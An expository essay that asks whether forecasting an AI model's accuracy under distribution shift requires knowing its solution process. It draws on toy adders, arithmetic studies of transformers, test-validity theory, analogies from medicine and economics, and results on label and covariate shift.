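# Whether knowing a model's solution process is needed to predict its performance under distribution shift

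## What the question asks, with two adding machines as the example

Distribution shift is a difference between the inputs an AI model was tested on and the inputs it later receives, or between the correct answers to those inputs. It happens in nearly every use of AI because developers test a model on one collection of examples and users then give it others, such as longer documents or text in an unfamiliar dialect. Inputs from the same source as the original collection are called in-distribution, and those from a different source out-of-distribution. A model's scores on the two can be very different. In *Rational Transductors* (2026), a transformer (the network design behind today's language models) learned to add twenty-digit numbers but got no sums right with hundred-digit numbers.

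Anyone who uses a model therefore has to predict how it will perform on untested inputs, and researchers disagree about what they need to know to do that. Some think they need to know the model's solution process, meaning the steps or computation it uses to turn an input into an answer. Two models can get the same score in different ways, and one of those ways may fail on new inputs. Others think scores are enough if they come from a wide enough range of inputs.

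Addition is a convenient example for explaining the disagreement because the right answer is never in doubt, most readers know the procedure, and researchers have studied it in networks of many sizes. This section uses two invented adding machines.

### Two adders with the same score

Adder A uses the method taught in schools. Working from right to left, it adds the two digits in each column and any carry from the column before, writes down the last digit of the sum, and carries a one to the left if the sum is ten or more. A column whose digits sum to nine never starts a carry, but it passes on any carry it receives.

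Adder B computes each digit of the answer from only that digit's column and the column immediately to its right, without keeping a running carry. It adds one only if the digits in the right-hand column sum to ten or more. This works for 48 + 27, since 8 + 7 is 15 and the tens digit becomes 4 + 2 + 1 = 7.

For 95 + 7, B writes 2 in the units column. The units column sums to 12, so B adds 1 to the 9 in the tens column, gets 10 and writes 0. The hundreds column is empty, and B adds nothing to it because the digits in the tens column sum to 9, which is less than 10. B therefore answers 002, while Adder A answers 102. B loses every carry that has to pass through a column whose digits sum to 9.

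On a test without such carries, both adders score 100%. A million more sums of the same kind would leave their records identical.

Both machines are realistic. Quirke, Neo and Barez (2024), in *Understanding Addition and Subtraction in Transformers*, trained small transformers that carry properly, most of which got fewer than ten questions in a million wrong. An earlier single-layer model reached 99% accuracy and answered 555 + 446 with 0901, as Adder B would. The accurate models have more layers, and 60% of their training examples were rare cases such as long runs of carries. Large language models learn mostly from ordinary text. *Separators Make Carry Propagation Learnable* (2026) argues that studies of these models tend not to find a proper carrying procedure because their training data did not require one.

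Testing on held-out examples, the usual precaution, does not distinguish the two kinds of machine either. In *Arithmetic OOD Failure Unfolds in Stages in Minimal GPTs*, Shintani (2026) held out a random fifth of the 10,000 sums of two numbers below 100. A simple program that only reassembles the column rules found in the remaining sums got every held-out sum right. When Shintani instead held out the sums with sustained chains of carries, the same program got none right.

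### Whether Adder B can add

That depends on how the ability is defined. In psychology, a construct is a trait that can't be observed directly and that a test is meant to measure. *AI Evaluation Should Require Standardized Item-Level Data Releases* (2026) applies the word to the capabilities people attribute to AI models. An outcome-defined construct is a capability defined only by results, such as "gives correct sums on these inputs". A process-defined construct depends partly on how the model does the task, such as "adds by carrying". Adder B has the outcome-defined capability on any set of inputs without the troublesome carries, but it lacks the process-defined one no matter how well it scores.

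*On the Measure of a Model* (2025) clearly states the outcome-defined view. If f(t) is a model's score on a task t, and Q is the mix of tasks it will face, then the model's "generality" is the average of f(t) over tasks from Q. This definition doesn't assume that any underlying trait produces the scores. The average depends on both the model and Q, so it may change when Q does, and predicting that change is the original forecasting problem.

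*The Evaluation Trap* (Kalaitzidis, 2026) argues that capabilities should be defined by process. By its criterion, a benchmark fails if a system can pass it without the target mechanism. A carry-free addition test fails because Adder B passes it. Human testing is traditionally less strict. As Zumbo, Maddox and Care note, the 2014 *Standards for Educational and Psychological Testing* list data on how people arrive at their responses as one of five sources of evidence that a test is valid.

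None of this settles the forecasting dispute. If "can add" means "adds by carrying", then by definition one must know a model's process to say whether it can add. But that definition doesn't determine whether one must know the process to forecast an outcome, such as how many of next month's sums will be correct. Adder B is simple enough that we can work out the answer exactly.

### Adder B on longer sums

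Let T(n) be the chance that B correctly adds two random n-digit numbers, where each digit, including the first, is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 9. Of the 100 equally likely pairs of digits in each column, 10 sum to nine, 45 sum to ten or more, and 45 sum to eight or less.

B gives a wrong answer exactly when the problem contains a bad pair, which is a column that sums to nine directly to the left of a column that sums to ten or more. Carries that run through several nines in a row don't need to be counted separately, because the rightmost nine and the column to its right already form a bad pair.

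Now lengthen an n-digit sum by one column on the left. B's accuracy falls only by the chance that the new column creates the first bad pair in the sum. For that to happen, the new column must sum to nine (probability 0.1) and its neighbour must sum to ten or more (probability 0.45). The n − 1 columns to the right of that neighbour must also be free of bad pairs, which has probability T(n − 1). The neighbour cannot form a bad pair with the column on its own right, since it would have to sum to nine to do so. The columns are independent, so the probabilities multiply to 0.045 T(n − 1), and

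T(n + 1) = T(n) − 0.045 T(n − 1), with T(0) = T(1) = 1.

The starting values hold because a sum with no columns or one column has no room for a bad pair.

| Digits | Adder B's accuracy | Ratio to the accuracy one digit shorter |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | |
| 2 | 95.5% | 0.9550 |
| 3 | 91.0% | 0.9529 |
| 4 | 86.7% | 0.9528 |
| 5 | 82.6% | 0.9528 |
| 20 | 40.0% | 0.9528 |

The right-hand column helps a forecaster who knows nothing about B's rule, because the ratio has settled by four digits. Multiplying the five-digit score of 82.6% by 0.9528 fifteen times gives 40%, the true figure for twenty digits. In practice the forecaster has measured scores rather than exact ones, and the repeated multiplication magnifies any error in them. With 10,000 random sums at four digits and another 10,000 at five, the forecast would typically be off by about four percentage points. With 1,000 at each length,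 it would be off by about twelve. The forecaster can reduce the error by testing more sums, without finding out how B works.

The same forecaster has no warning that adder B always answers 900 to 999 + 1. There are a million possible pairs of three-digit numbers (counting those with leading zeros), so a random test of 1,000 sums has about one chance in a thousand of including this one. The shape of the curve doesn't reveal this error either. A third machine that carries correctly but gets each column wrong at random 4.7% of the time would lose accuracy at almost the same rate as B, yet it would get 999 + 1 right about 86% of the time.

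Someone who knows the rule can derive the 40% and identify which sums fail. They can also predict accuracy on mixes of sums that the curve does not describe. Suppose B's job is to add 1 to random twenty-digit numbers, as a counter would. It then fails only when the number ends in 99, so its accuracy is 99%. A forecaster who had learned from random sums that B gets 40% of twenty-digit sums right would be off by 59 points. A sample of counting sums would have corrected the forecast without the rule, but only if someone had thought to take one.

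### Three kinds of evidence

The forecaster with the table is using outcome sampling, which means measuring a model's results on many inputs or distributions without examining how it gets them. Most published tests provide this kind of evidence. The survey *Multimodal Embodied Agents* (2026) covers 64 benchmarks, many of them for AI agents that operate computers or robots, and only 15 include a measure that links failures to a specific capability.

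*AI-rithmetic* (Bie, Dick and colleagues, 2026) reports results for leading models of 2025 that are roughly similar to the table for Adder B. Each model was given 100 random sums at every length from one digit to a hundred. Accuracy fell well below 100% as the numbers grew, except in a version of Gemini 2.5 Pro that could run code. Many of the mistakes were carries wrongly made in a column summing to nine or missed in a column summing to ten, and a simple formula fitted these mistakes fairly well. If a model has a chance p of making an error at each such column, it adds n of them correctly with probability (1 − p)ⁿ, which falls by a steady ratio with each such column, as in the table.

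The GPT-5 results show a limit of the method. Its accuracy was higher at lengths divisible by three, apparently because the software that prepares its input splits long numbers into groups of three digits. A ratio from two neighbouring lengths would therefore depend on which two the forecaster picked.

A tester who looks only at answers can also choose inputs on which two suspected processes would differ. The single sum 95 + 7 is enough to distinguish the two adders. Teachers have long worked this way. Brown and Van Lehn, who used diagnostic programs on thousands of pupils' work, called a child's errors systematic if some procedure would produce the same wrong answers. Feldman, Cho and colleagues (2018), in *Automatic Diagnosis of Students' Misconceptions in K-8 Mathematics*, built a system that infers such faulty procedures from the answers.

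The closest match to Adder B in language models comes from this sort of test. Models write the leftmost digit of an answer first, and *The Lookahead Limitation* (Baeumel, van Genabith and Ostermann, 2025) proposes that they use only the next column to the right to predict whether a carry is coming. When that column sums to nine, it isn't enough to tell, and the model would have to guess. The paper tests this with five sets of 100 three-digit sums, each with a different carry situation. The small open models Mistral-7B and Gemma-7B did poorly on the first digit only in the two sets where the middle column sums to nine. One of those sets has no carries at all (such as 256 + 142), so these models differ from Adder B, which would get every sum in it right.

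Their average scores are much weaker evidence for the same rule. Baeumel and colleagues calculated that a one-column lookahead should get 97.4% of first digits right, and found that, without worked examples in the prompt, Gemma got 97.1% right and Mistral 94.6%. But the calculation treats all nineteen possible column sums as equally likely. With random digits, a sum of nine comes up one time in ten, which lowers the prediction to 95%, closer to Mistral's score but further from Gemma's. Many candidate rules predict averages close to these, so it takes the five chosen sets to tell the rules apart.

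The last kind of evidence comes from inside the model. Quirke and Barez (2023), in *Understanding Addition in Transformers*, studied the one-layer adder mentioned above. They disabled parts of the model to see what depended on them, a method called ablation, and traced which digits each part used. They concluded that the model uses two columns to the right, one more than Adder B. From this they predicted that it would fail when a carry has to travel further, as in 445 + 555, and it did. Knowing the process let them identify failing inputs that random testing would seldom have found.

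Even so, the model should answer 555 + 446 with 0001 under the two-column rule, but Quirke and colleagues later gave its answer as 0901. At least one of the two descriptions seems to be off by a column, and a forecaster who relied on the wrong one would misidentify some of the sums the model gets wrong.

Evidence from a model's internals also varies in strength. In the small binary adders of *NCPU* (2026), removing one channel of the network broke exactly the additions that need a carry, although only ten of the test sums needed none. Dalton (2026), in *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models*, found weaker evidence in a larger model, Olmo-3-7B. He could read the carries from its internal activity, but when he altered that activity to flip a carry, the answer changed as predicted in at most 12.5% of 64 cases, and never with a cruder method. So a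 carry that a researcher can read inside a model may not be the one the model uses, or may be only part of what it uses.

### Three claims that sound alike

People who say that forecasting "needs" the process may mean different things. The strongest version is that nobody can justifiably forecast performance under any distribution shift without knowing the process. Adder B challenges this claim, because someone who had never heard of the rule could use the ratio to forecast 40% for twenty-digit sums. A defender can reply that the forecaster was lucky, or tacitly assumed that longer sums would behave like shorter ones. The formal arguments on both sides depend largely on that reply.

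A weaker claim is that knowing the process is useful. It may improve a forecast, make it unnecessary to run thousands of test sums, or help identify the inputs that will fail. This is plainly true for the adders, but for real models it has to be measured, because their processes are harder to establish and researchers get them wrong. Kalaitzidis accepts a test of this kind for his own framework. He writes that it should be rejected if standard benchmarks predict behaviour in genuinely new conditions at least as well as criteria based on mechanism.

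The remaining claim is that predicting performance requires knowledge of the process for some shifts but not for others. A and B have identical records on the earlier test without troublesome carries, so a method that uses only the record must give the same forecast for both machines. If the next batch consists of sums like 999 + 1, one machine will score 100% and the other 0%, so the forecast must be badly wrong for at least one of them. If the next batch is more carry-free sums, the record is enough. It is hard to tell in advance which kind of batch is coming, because sums with a nine in the wrong place do not look unusual to someone who doesn't know that nines matter.

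## Arguments for and against needing the process

The argument for needing the process has three premises and a conclusion:

1. Two models can earn equal scores on a test by different solution processes.
2. Those processes give different answers to some new inputs.
3. The old scores cannot show which process a model has.
4. So anyone forecasting a model's performance on new inputs needs to know its process.

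The conclusion doesn't quite follow, even when all three premises hold. The argument looks strong partly because the two adders fit all three, but other pairs of models fit them less well.

### Testing the steps

Different processes can produce equal scores. A lookup table that stores the answers to a finite test will score as well as a model that works them out. This is a concern only when there is some reason to suspect that a model is relying on stored answers, but with language models there sometimes is. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns et al., 2025) discusses GSM8K, a popular set of school maths problems. Scores dropped significantly when researchers tested models on a new set of similar questions, probably because the original questions or something close to them had got into the training data.

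However, different processes can give the same answers. Merge sort and quicksort, two standard ways to sort a list of numbers, work quite differently but always return the same list. A forecaster who only cares whether the output is right therefore doesn't need to know which one a program uses.

Where two processes do disagree, it matters how often. Let D be the set of inputs on which they give different answers, and let Q be the mix of inputs the model will face. Outside D the two processes are right together or wrong together, so their accuracies on Q can differ by no more than the share of Q that lies in D. If that share is 2%, someone who mistakes one process for the other will misjudge accuracy by two percentage points at most. That is why confusing the two adders would ruin a forecast for random twenty-digit sums but barely affect one for counting. (A small share can still matter a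 great deal if those failures are expensive.)

Whether the old scores can reveal the process depends on what the old test contained. If a share p of its source lies in D, a random test of n questions includes at least one input from D with probability 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ, which is 95% for p = 1% and n = 300. When the test does include such an input, a tester who is considering both candidate processes can tell them apart by looking at the individual answers. A tester who sees only the total score, or hasn't thought of the right candidate, will probably mistake an occasional wrong answer for noise. The premise that the old scores can't reveal the process is safest when the old test had no inputs from D.

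Even if a model's old scores were no evidence of its performance under distribution shift, a forecaster would need to know the model's solution process only if no other information would suffice. The argument for needing the process therefore depends on that further premise, which defenders of outcome sampling reject.

### The reply from sampling

Those who think the process is not needed reply that if two processes behave differently on new inputs, the difference will show up in which answers are right and wrong, and a tester can count those. Someone who draws m inputs at random from the new distribution and marks the model's answers gets an estimate of its accuracy. The standard error, which is the typical size of the sampling error, is √(a(1 − a)/m), where a is the true accuracy. With 400 inputs, it is at most 2.5 percentage points. The formula does not depend on how the model works, so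 it applies even when nobody knows the model's method.

A single shift from which the forecaster can sample is enough to refute the strongest version of the claim, that knowing the process is needed to predict performance under every shift.

The weaker versions of the claim that the process is needed survive because sampling has limits. Under some shifts, testers can't measure performance on a sample because the inputs don't exist yet or nobody knows the right answers. A modest sample also gives little evidence about rare failures. A model with error rate e answers m random inputs all correctly with probability (1 − e)ᵐ, which falls to 5% when e is about 3/m. So after m correct answers in a row, a tester can be 95% confident only that the error rate is below about 3/m. Showing at that confidence that a model errs less than once in a million inputs takes about three million correct answers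 in a row.

Someone who thinks the process is needed can also object that sampling changes the question. The hard problem is to predict performance on a new distribution before seeing any results from it. Once the forecaster has sampled the distribution, it is no longer new, and the sample predicts further results just as any test predicts results on similar data.

That objection is fair, but it also applies to the argument for needing the process. Someone who knows how a model handled the old inputs still has to assume that it will handle new ones the same way. The obvious way to check this assumption is to observe the model on some of the new inputs.

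### Whether the correct algorithm guarantees success

How much knowing the process helps a forecaster depends on an assumption that Huang, Tao and colleagues (2025), in *Internal Causal Mechanisms Robustly Predict Language Model Out-of-Distribution Behaviors*, describe as common. The assumption is that a model generalizes "if and only if it has induced a mechanism that implements a 'correct' algorithm" for the task, provided that such an algorithm exists. This makes a correct mechanism both necessary and sufficient for generalization, and either claim can be false.

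A model can succeed without a correct algorithm, contrary to one argument for needing to know its process. A faulty process succeeds whenever the new inputs happen to avoid its faults, as Adder B does on carry-free sums, and it can even succeed on nearly all inputs. A version of B that looked six columns to the right instead of one would fail only when six columns in a row sum to nine just to the left of a column that sums to ten or more. This happens in about six of every million random twenty-digit sums, so someone who forecast near-perfect accuracy from its scores would be right.

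If generalizing means succeeding on every possible input, the claim is close to true by definition, but it then doesn't help anyone predict a model's results on next month's inputs.

The other claim, that a model with a correct algorithm will succeed, does not always hold, because the model also has to read the input properly and carry out each step correctly. If a procedure has a hundred steps and each one works 99% of the time, independently of the others, the whole procedure works only 37% of the time. Michael Kane (1990), in *An Argument-based Approach to Validation*, quotes the psychologist Lee Cronbach making a similar point about people. Answering a single test question takes dozens of processes, beginning with hearing the instructions. In Cronbach's view, a tester can describe a question by one process only when certain that everyone will manage all the others.

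Huang and colleagues accept that input features that are irrelevant to the task also affect a model's answers to some extent. In one of their tasks, accuracy fell when they replaced a dollar sign with a lira sign.

A shift can also change which algorithm is correct. A program that always reads 03/04 as the third of April is right in London but wrong in New York.

### Extrapolation in the theory of testing

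People who design tests for humans have dealt with this problem for much longer. Kane, a specialist in educational measurement, proposed treating the interpretation of a score as an argument, with the score as a premise, a prediction or decision about the person as the conclusion, and several inferences in between. Validating the interpretation means checking those inferences, beginning with the most doubtful.

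*A contemporary approach to validity arguments*, a guide to the later form of Kane's framework, lists four steps in such an argument. Suppose a company wants to use a model that scores 80% on a coding benchmark. Scoring goes from the model's programs to marks, and generalisation goes from this set of problems to others like them. Extrapolation goes from benchmark problems to the company's own code, and the implications step goes from there to the decision to use the model. Adding another thousand benchmark problems would strengthen the generalisation but not the extrapolation.

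Kane saw no sharp line between the two in practice, because testers rarely draw a random sample from all the situations they care about.

The evidence for an extrapolation can be analytic or empirical. Analytic evidence indicates that the test and the target involve the same processes, while empirical evidence indicates that people who score well on the test also do well on the target. *Validation of educational assessments*, a primer, gives the authenticity of the test's context as an example of evidence for extrapolation.

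Kane's main example can draw on both kinds. A college gives new students an algebra test, then sends those who pass to calculus and the rest to a remedial course. To get analytic evidence, someone could work out which algebraic skills the calculus course uses and check that the test covers them. To get empirical evidence, someone could see whether students above the pass mark do well in calculus and those below it do badly. (This would mean letting some low scorers into the calculus course.)

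These two kinds of evidence can conflict. Kane considers a calculus instructor who teaches the necessary algebra during the course. The test could then measure algebra well but be a poor guide to who is ready for calculus. A forecaster with only the analytic evidence would understand the students' algebra skills but mispredict how they would do in the course.

But if that instructor leaves and the replacement expects students to know algebra already, the college will make wrong predictions from the earlier years' correlations. Someone who had analysed the course would know what had changed.

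Kane and Robert Mislevy later contrasted two ways to interpret a score in a chapter of Ercikan and Pellegrino's *Validation of Score Meaning for the Next Generation of Assessments* (2017). A process-model interpretation describes how well someone carries out particular steps, such as handling carries in two-digit addition, while a trait interpretation describes a broad ability, such as reading.

Nobody has a full model of the processes involved in reading, but Kane and Mislevy argue that evidence about process still helps. For instance, a tester can find out whether people answer questions about a passage using what they already knew instead of what they read. If they do, their scores are less useful for predicting how they would cope with an unfamiliar text.

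Ercikan and Pellegrino go further, writing in their introduction that other types of evidence have questionable value without supporting evidence about how people arrive at their responses. This seems too strong when the aim is only to forecast results. A college whose courses and students stayed much the same could place students well for years using the correlation alone.

In 1983, the psychologist Susan Embretson drew a related distinction between construct representation and nomothetic span. Construct representation concerns the processes, strategies and knowledge that people use to answer a test's questions. Researchers study it by proposing a theory of those processes and checking whether it predicts which questions are hard. Nomothetic span concerns how people's test scores relate to other measures of them, such as their grades. The two require different studies, and test scores can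 have strong, well-documented correlations with other measures even when nobody knows much about how people answer the questions.

Kane and Mislevy describe an example of the first kind of study, which uses progressive matrices, puzzles in which people work out the rules behind a pattern. In 1990 Carpenter, Just and Shell wrote programs that solve these puzzles using explicit rules and a list of goals. The better program solved about as many puzzles as high-scoring college students, and its success rates across the puzzles had a correlation of 0.9 with the students' rates. A program with fewer rules and less capacity to track goals solved fewer puzzles and tended to miss the ones that lower-scoring students missed.

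That is good evidence about process, but it doesn't establish how well the puzzles predict anything else. Establishing that requires the nomothetic span, which relies on correlations, and these describe a particular population. People who are skilled at competition maths may also tend to be able to multiply large numbers, but the two skills need not go together in language models, which learn in a different way.

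### What a review of AI benchmarks recommends

Bean and colleagues give such an example using the AIME, an American mathematics competition. It doesn't allow calculators, so its questions use numbers that keep the arithmetic easy. Many developers test language models on these questions. Bean and colleagues warn that a model's score on them would not predict its performance on the same sort of problem with larger numbers, which were difficult for language models. In Kane's terms, the extrapolation fails, and a forecaster could anticipate this by noticing which skills the test leaves out.

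Their warning comes from a review in which 29 experts examined 445 benchmarks from leading conferences. Only 53.4% of the articles presented evidence that the benchmark measured what its authors claimed. The most relevant figure for extrapolation is that 31.2% compared results with a more realistic setting. Fewer than a tenth of the benchmarks used complete real-world tasks.

Bean and colleagues also say that for many of the abilities researchers want to measure, how a model reaches an answer matters as much as whether the answer is right. Their main worry is memorisation. They suggest defining disputed terms partly by what doesn't count, for example by saying that repeating memorised answers is not reasoning. Reasoning is then defined by the process, so a correct answer is not enough to show it. But memorisation doesn't make every forecast unreliable. If users will ask the same questions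 that the model has memorised, its old score should predict its new one very well.

Yet nothing on their checklist for benchmark designers requires direct evidence of a model's process. The checklist recommends holding back some questions, testing for contamination, varying the inputs in ways known to cause language models to fail, and analysing the errors. Someone could do most of this by looking only at outcomes, provided they chose the inputs with a suspected process in mind. So the review supports the claim that thinking about the process is useful, but it doesn't show that a forecaster has to know the process.

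### The same dispute in medicine

Philosophers of science have debated a similar step from studied cases to unstudied ones. In *What's successful extrapolation*, Khosrowi focuses on extrapolating from a population where researchers have measured a causal effect to a different target population.

Daniel Steel's book *Across the Boundaries* (2008) is about how to justify extrapolation. Trott explains in *Escaping the extrapolator's circle* that Steel's running example is whether scientists can infer that aflatoxins cause cancer in humans because they do in rats.

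One answer is that researchers can extrapolate from rats to humans if the mechanism is the same in both species. But to know that, they would have to study the mechanism in humans, and if they could study it thoroughly enough, they wouldn't need the rats. Steel called this the extrapolator's circle. Watching a model work on new inputs raises a similar problem, because anyone who could confirm the whole process on those inputs could apparently have just checked the answers.

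Steel's solution was that researchers need to compare only parts of the two mechanisms. They first work out the mechanism in the animal, then identify the stages at which the species are likely to differ, and compare those. They can often skip the early stages, because an early difference that matters to the result should also show up in later stages. For example, liver enzymes turn aflatoxin into a reactive compound that binds to DNA. Researchers can look for the damaged DNA in people who have eaten contaminated food, without tracing every earlier reaction or giving anyone the poison.

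This reduces the circularity but doesn't remove it, because researchers must already know something about humans to tell which stages are likely to differ.

Huang and colleagues propose a similar approach for language models. They identify a mechanism on familiar inputs, then check whether the model computes the same key intermediate quantities on a new input. This check doesn't require knowing the right answer to the new input, so it can be used in some cases where sampling outcomes is impossible.

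Jeremy Howick, Paul Glasziou and Jeffrey Aronson (2013) were more doubtful about relying on mechanisms in medicine. They pointed out that knowledge of mechanisms is often incomplete, that findings from tightly controlled laboratories may not apply elsewhere, and that mechanisms sometimes behave paradoxically. They also thought the extrapolator's circle remained a problem.

A well-known medical case shows this danger. Heart attack survivors with many irregular heartbeats were more likely to die suddenly, so doctors gave them drugs that suppress such beats. The drugs worked as intended on the heartbeat, but in the Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial, which reported its first results in 1989, more than twice as many patients died on two of the drugs as on a placebo. Doctors discovered their mistake about survival only through a trial that counted deaths.

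Howick and his colleagues still thought that knowledge of mechanisms could reduce the problem of extrapolation in medicine if researchers dealt with these difficulties, but that nothing would solve it completely.

### The same dispute in economics

Milton Friedman gave the classic defence of judging by outcomes in his 1953 essay "The Methodology of Positive Economics". He argued that economists should judge a theory by its predictions and not by whether its assumptions are realistic. An expert billiard player doesn't solve equations before each shot, but a theory that treats him as if he did will predict his shots well.

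Friedman accepted that a successful formula doesn't work everywhere. The usual formula for falling bodies ignores air resistance, so it predicts the fall of a ball from a roof well but that of a feather badly. Anyone using the formula has to know when it works. They can learn this by dropping many objects, but someone who understands air resistance can also make a good guess about an object that nobody has dropped yet.

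Robert Lucas argued in 1976 that economists were making forecasts outside the circumstances in which their formulas worked. They fitted the formulas to past data and used them to predict the effects of new policies. But the relationships in those formulas depended on people's decisions, which depended on what people expected the government to do, so a new policy could change the relationships.

One of his examples was household spending, illustrated here with invented numbers. Suppose that in the past households spent 90 cents of every extra dollar they earned, and that most of those increases were permanent. The government then gives each household a one-time payment of $100. The old relationship predicts that a household will spend $90 of it, but a household that plans ahead may spread the money over many years and spend only $10 in the first. More data from the same period would not correct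 this error, because it would only make the estimate of the old relationship more precise.

Lucas wanted economists to model how people make these decisions, so that they could work out what people would do under a different policy. Such a model can also be wrong, and economists can still apply Friedman's test to it by comparing its predictions with what households go on to spend. Lucas thought his criticism mattered only occasionally for short-term forecasting, but was fundamental when economists wanted to predict the effects of a policy change.

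## What every forecast must assume about the shift

Forecasting is easiest when the forecaster can draw a random sample of the new inputs and knows the right answers to them. Researchers call the distribution behind the old results the source, the new distribution the target, and an input paired with its right answer a labelled example.

As in the reply from sampling, the forecaster can then estimate average accuracy without knowing the model's process. By Hoeffding's inequality, the accuracy measured on n independent random items will miss the true accuracy by t or more with probability at most 2exp(−2nt²). For n = 1,000 and t = 0.043 this bound is 5%, so 1,000 items give the accuracy to within 4.3 percentage points at 95% confidence. If the model makes no mistakes on them, the earlier limit of 3/m puts its failure rate below about 0.3%. The forecaster only has to assume that later inputs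 will come from the same distribution as the sample.

A failure rate below 0.3% may still be far too high. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) point out in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* that test sets typically contain hundreds to thousands of queries, while deployed language models answer billions a day. A 0.3% failure rate would produce three million failures per billion queries.

A model with good average accuracy can also fail on every input in some group. If that group makes up 2% of the target, it lowers accuracy by at most two points, which is less than the margin of error. About 20 of the 1,000 items would come from the group, so a tester who looked at them separately would notice that the model failed on all of them. But 20 items give a group's accuracy only to within 30 points. By the same inequality, estimating the accuracy of a hundred groups at once, each to within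 4.3 points, requires about 2,250 labelled items per group, or 225,000 in all.

Han, Qu and colleagues (2026), in *The Label Complexity of Useful Class-Conditional Prediction Sets under Distribution Shift*, studied a similar problem for classifiers that return several plausible labels when unsure. They wanted the returned labels to include the right one often enough for every class, without returning needlessly many. With K classes, the number of labelled examples needed grows in proportion to K log K, and they proved that no plan with fixed numbers of examples per class can avoid this growth in the worst case.

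Random samples are also a poor guide to performance on inputs that somebody chooses. An attacker needs to find only one input that makes the model fail and can then send it repeatedly. If a malicious customer of Adder B sent only 999 + 1, the failure rate would be 100%.

### When the forecaster has inputs but no answers

Correct answers are often expensive or slow to get. A clinic can record a patient's fever today but may wait days for the diagnosis.

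A hypothetical program diagnoses flu if a patient has a fever and a cold otherwise. When a clinic tested it, half the patients had flu and half had colds. Fever occurred in 90% of the flu cases and 30% of the colds, so 60% of all patients had a fever. The program correctly diagnosed 90% of the flu cases and 70% of the colds, for an accuracy of 80%. This month 84% of patients have a fever. How accurate is the program now?

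There may be a flu epidemic, in which case flu and colds cause fever as often as before but more patients have flu. This is label shift, in which the mix of right answers changes but the distribution of inputs for each answer stays the same. If q is the share of patients with flu, then 0.9q + 0.3(1 − q) = 0.84, so q is 0.9. The program's accuracy is then 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.7, or 88%.

The clinic may instead have started telling some people without a fever to stay at home. A patient with a fever still has a 75% chance of having flu, and one without a fever still has an 87.5% chance of having a cold. This is covariate shift, in which the mix of inputs changes but the probability of each answer, given the input, stays the same. The accuracy is now 0.84 × 0.75 + 0.16 × 0.875, or 77%.

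| | Original test | Label shift (epidemic) | Covariate shift (stay-at-home advice) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patients with a fever | 60% | 84% | 84% |
| Patients with flu | 50% | 90% | 65% |
| Accuracy on patients with a fever | 75% | 96% | 75% |
| Accuracy on patients without one | 88% | 44% | 88% |
| Overall accuracy | 80% | 88% | 77% |

The forecaster here knows the program's whole solution process, which is a single rule, but that doesn't help to choose between 88% and 77%. Recording the temperatures of more patients wouldn't help either. Knowing why more patients have a fever would help. A few diagnoses would also help, because about 48 of every 50 patients with a fever would have flu in the epidemic, compared with 37 or 38 if the clinic had been keeping people away.

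### The general result

Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2022) proved a general version of this in *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance*. Their forecaster has the classifier and knows the exact source distribution of inputs and labels, as well as the target distribution of inputs. The target accuracy is identifiable if only one value is consistent with what the forecaster knows and assumes. By Proposition 1, a forecaster who assumes nothing about the classifier can identify the target accuracy if and only if the known distributions and the assumptions about the shift together determine the probability of each label for each target input.

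Someone who knows those probabilities can run the classifier on the target inputs and calculate how often it will be right.

For the other direction, suppose there are two classes and two sets of label probabilities that both fit everything the forecaster knows but differ for some inputs. Garg and colleagues construct a classifier that, on each of those inputs, picks the class that is less probable under the first set than under the second. This classifier is less accurate if the first set is true than if the second is, and the forecaster cannot tell which is true.

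The proof uses a classifier chosen to make the result hold, so it doesn't show that every classifier's accuracy is unidentifiable. For example, a program that tosses a coin to choose between two classes will be right half the time however the labels change.

It follows that, without assumptions about the classifier, no method of estimating accuracy works for every kind of shift. A method given the same information must produce the same estimate, and for the clinic that estimate can't be both 88% and 77%. This limit also applies to the method Garg and colleagues propose, which counts the target inputs on which a classifier's confidence exceeds a threshold set on source data.

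They also describe a case in which label shift and covariate shift can imply the same error rate for some classifiers, although they say the rates differ for every classifier. If fever occurred in 90% of flu cases and only 10% of colds, the diagnosis program would be 90% accurate under either assumption, whatever share of patients had a fever. The forecaster would then not need to choose between the two assumptions. Both would still be wrong if a new strain of flu rarely caused a fever.

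### Choosing an assumption

Once the forecaster chooses an assumption, they reweight the source results. Under covariate shift, each source example counts in proportion to p_t(x)/p_s(x), the frequency of its input in the target divided by its frequency in the source. For the clinic, a patient with a fever counts 0.84/0.60 = 1.4 times and one without counts 0.16/0.40 = 0.4 times. Under label shift, the weights depend on the labels instead, so a flu patient counts 0.9/0.5 = 1.8 times and a patient with a cold counts 0.2 times.

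Calculating the label weights requires the new share of each label, which nobody has observed. *Detecting and Correcting for Label Shift with Black Box Predictors* (2018) estimates these shares by comparing a classifier's predictions on unlabelled target inputs with its performance on the source data, much as the equation for q did above. The method uses only the classifier's predictions, so it doesn't require knowing how the classifier reaches them. But it fails if the classifier can't distinguish the classes. For example, if flu and colds caused fever equally often, the number of fevers would give no information about q.

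Justifying the assumption is harder. *Beyond the Training Distribution* (2026) notes that observable data can't directly test the assumption of covariate shift. *Factorizable joint shift revisited* (Tasche, 2026) describes covariate shift and label shift as arguably the most popular assumptions, but adds that critics find them insufficient for common tasks, and studies a broader kind of shift that includes both. A clinic could easily face both at once, for example if an epidemic began in the same week as a new admissions policy.

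Knowing which features a model relies on wouldn't be enough to predict its performance under shift either. *Beyond Discrepancy* (2024) gives an example with two features, in which no amount of labelled source data and unlabelled target data shows which one a classifier should use. A researcher who inspected a model and found that it used one of them would know which feature to worry about, but would still need some target labels, or knowledge of how the labels arise, to predict whether the model would succeed.

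### When the answers are fixed but the inputs are new

In arithmetic, the correct answer to a sum never changes, and a calculator can supply it. If the forecaster can run the model on the kinds of sums it will be given, testing an ordinary sample of them is enough to predict its performance. But there are always sums longer than the longest ones tested, and people sometimes have to choose a model before they can run it on the hardest tasks.

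Reweighting doesn't work for inputs that cannot occur in the source. An input's weight is its probability in the target divided by its probability in the source, so if the source contains no hundred-digit sums, the weight for one would require dividing by zero. Garg and colleagues' definition of covariate shift therefore requires that every target input could also have occurred in the source.

The forecaster here lacks an assumption about the model. *Why Cannot Neural Networks Master Extrapolation?* (2025) calls extrapolation ill-posed in general, because a function can behave in infinitely many ways outside the sampled region. The paper is about the functions that networks try to learn, but the point also holds for how a model's accuracy varies with the length of a sum. A model with perfect accuracy up to twenty digits could have any accuracy at twenty-one. *Progression* (2024) likewise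 notes that any extrapolation method with statistical guarantees needs additional assumptions about structure or regularity.

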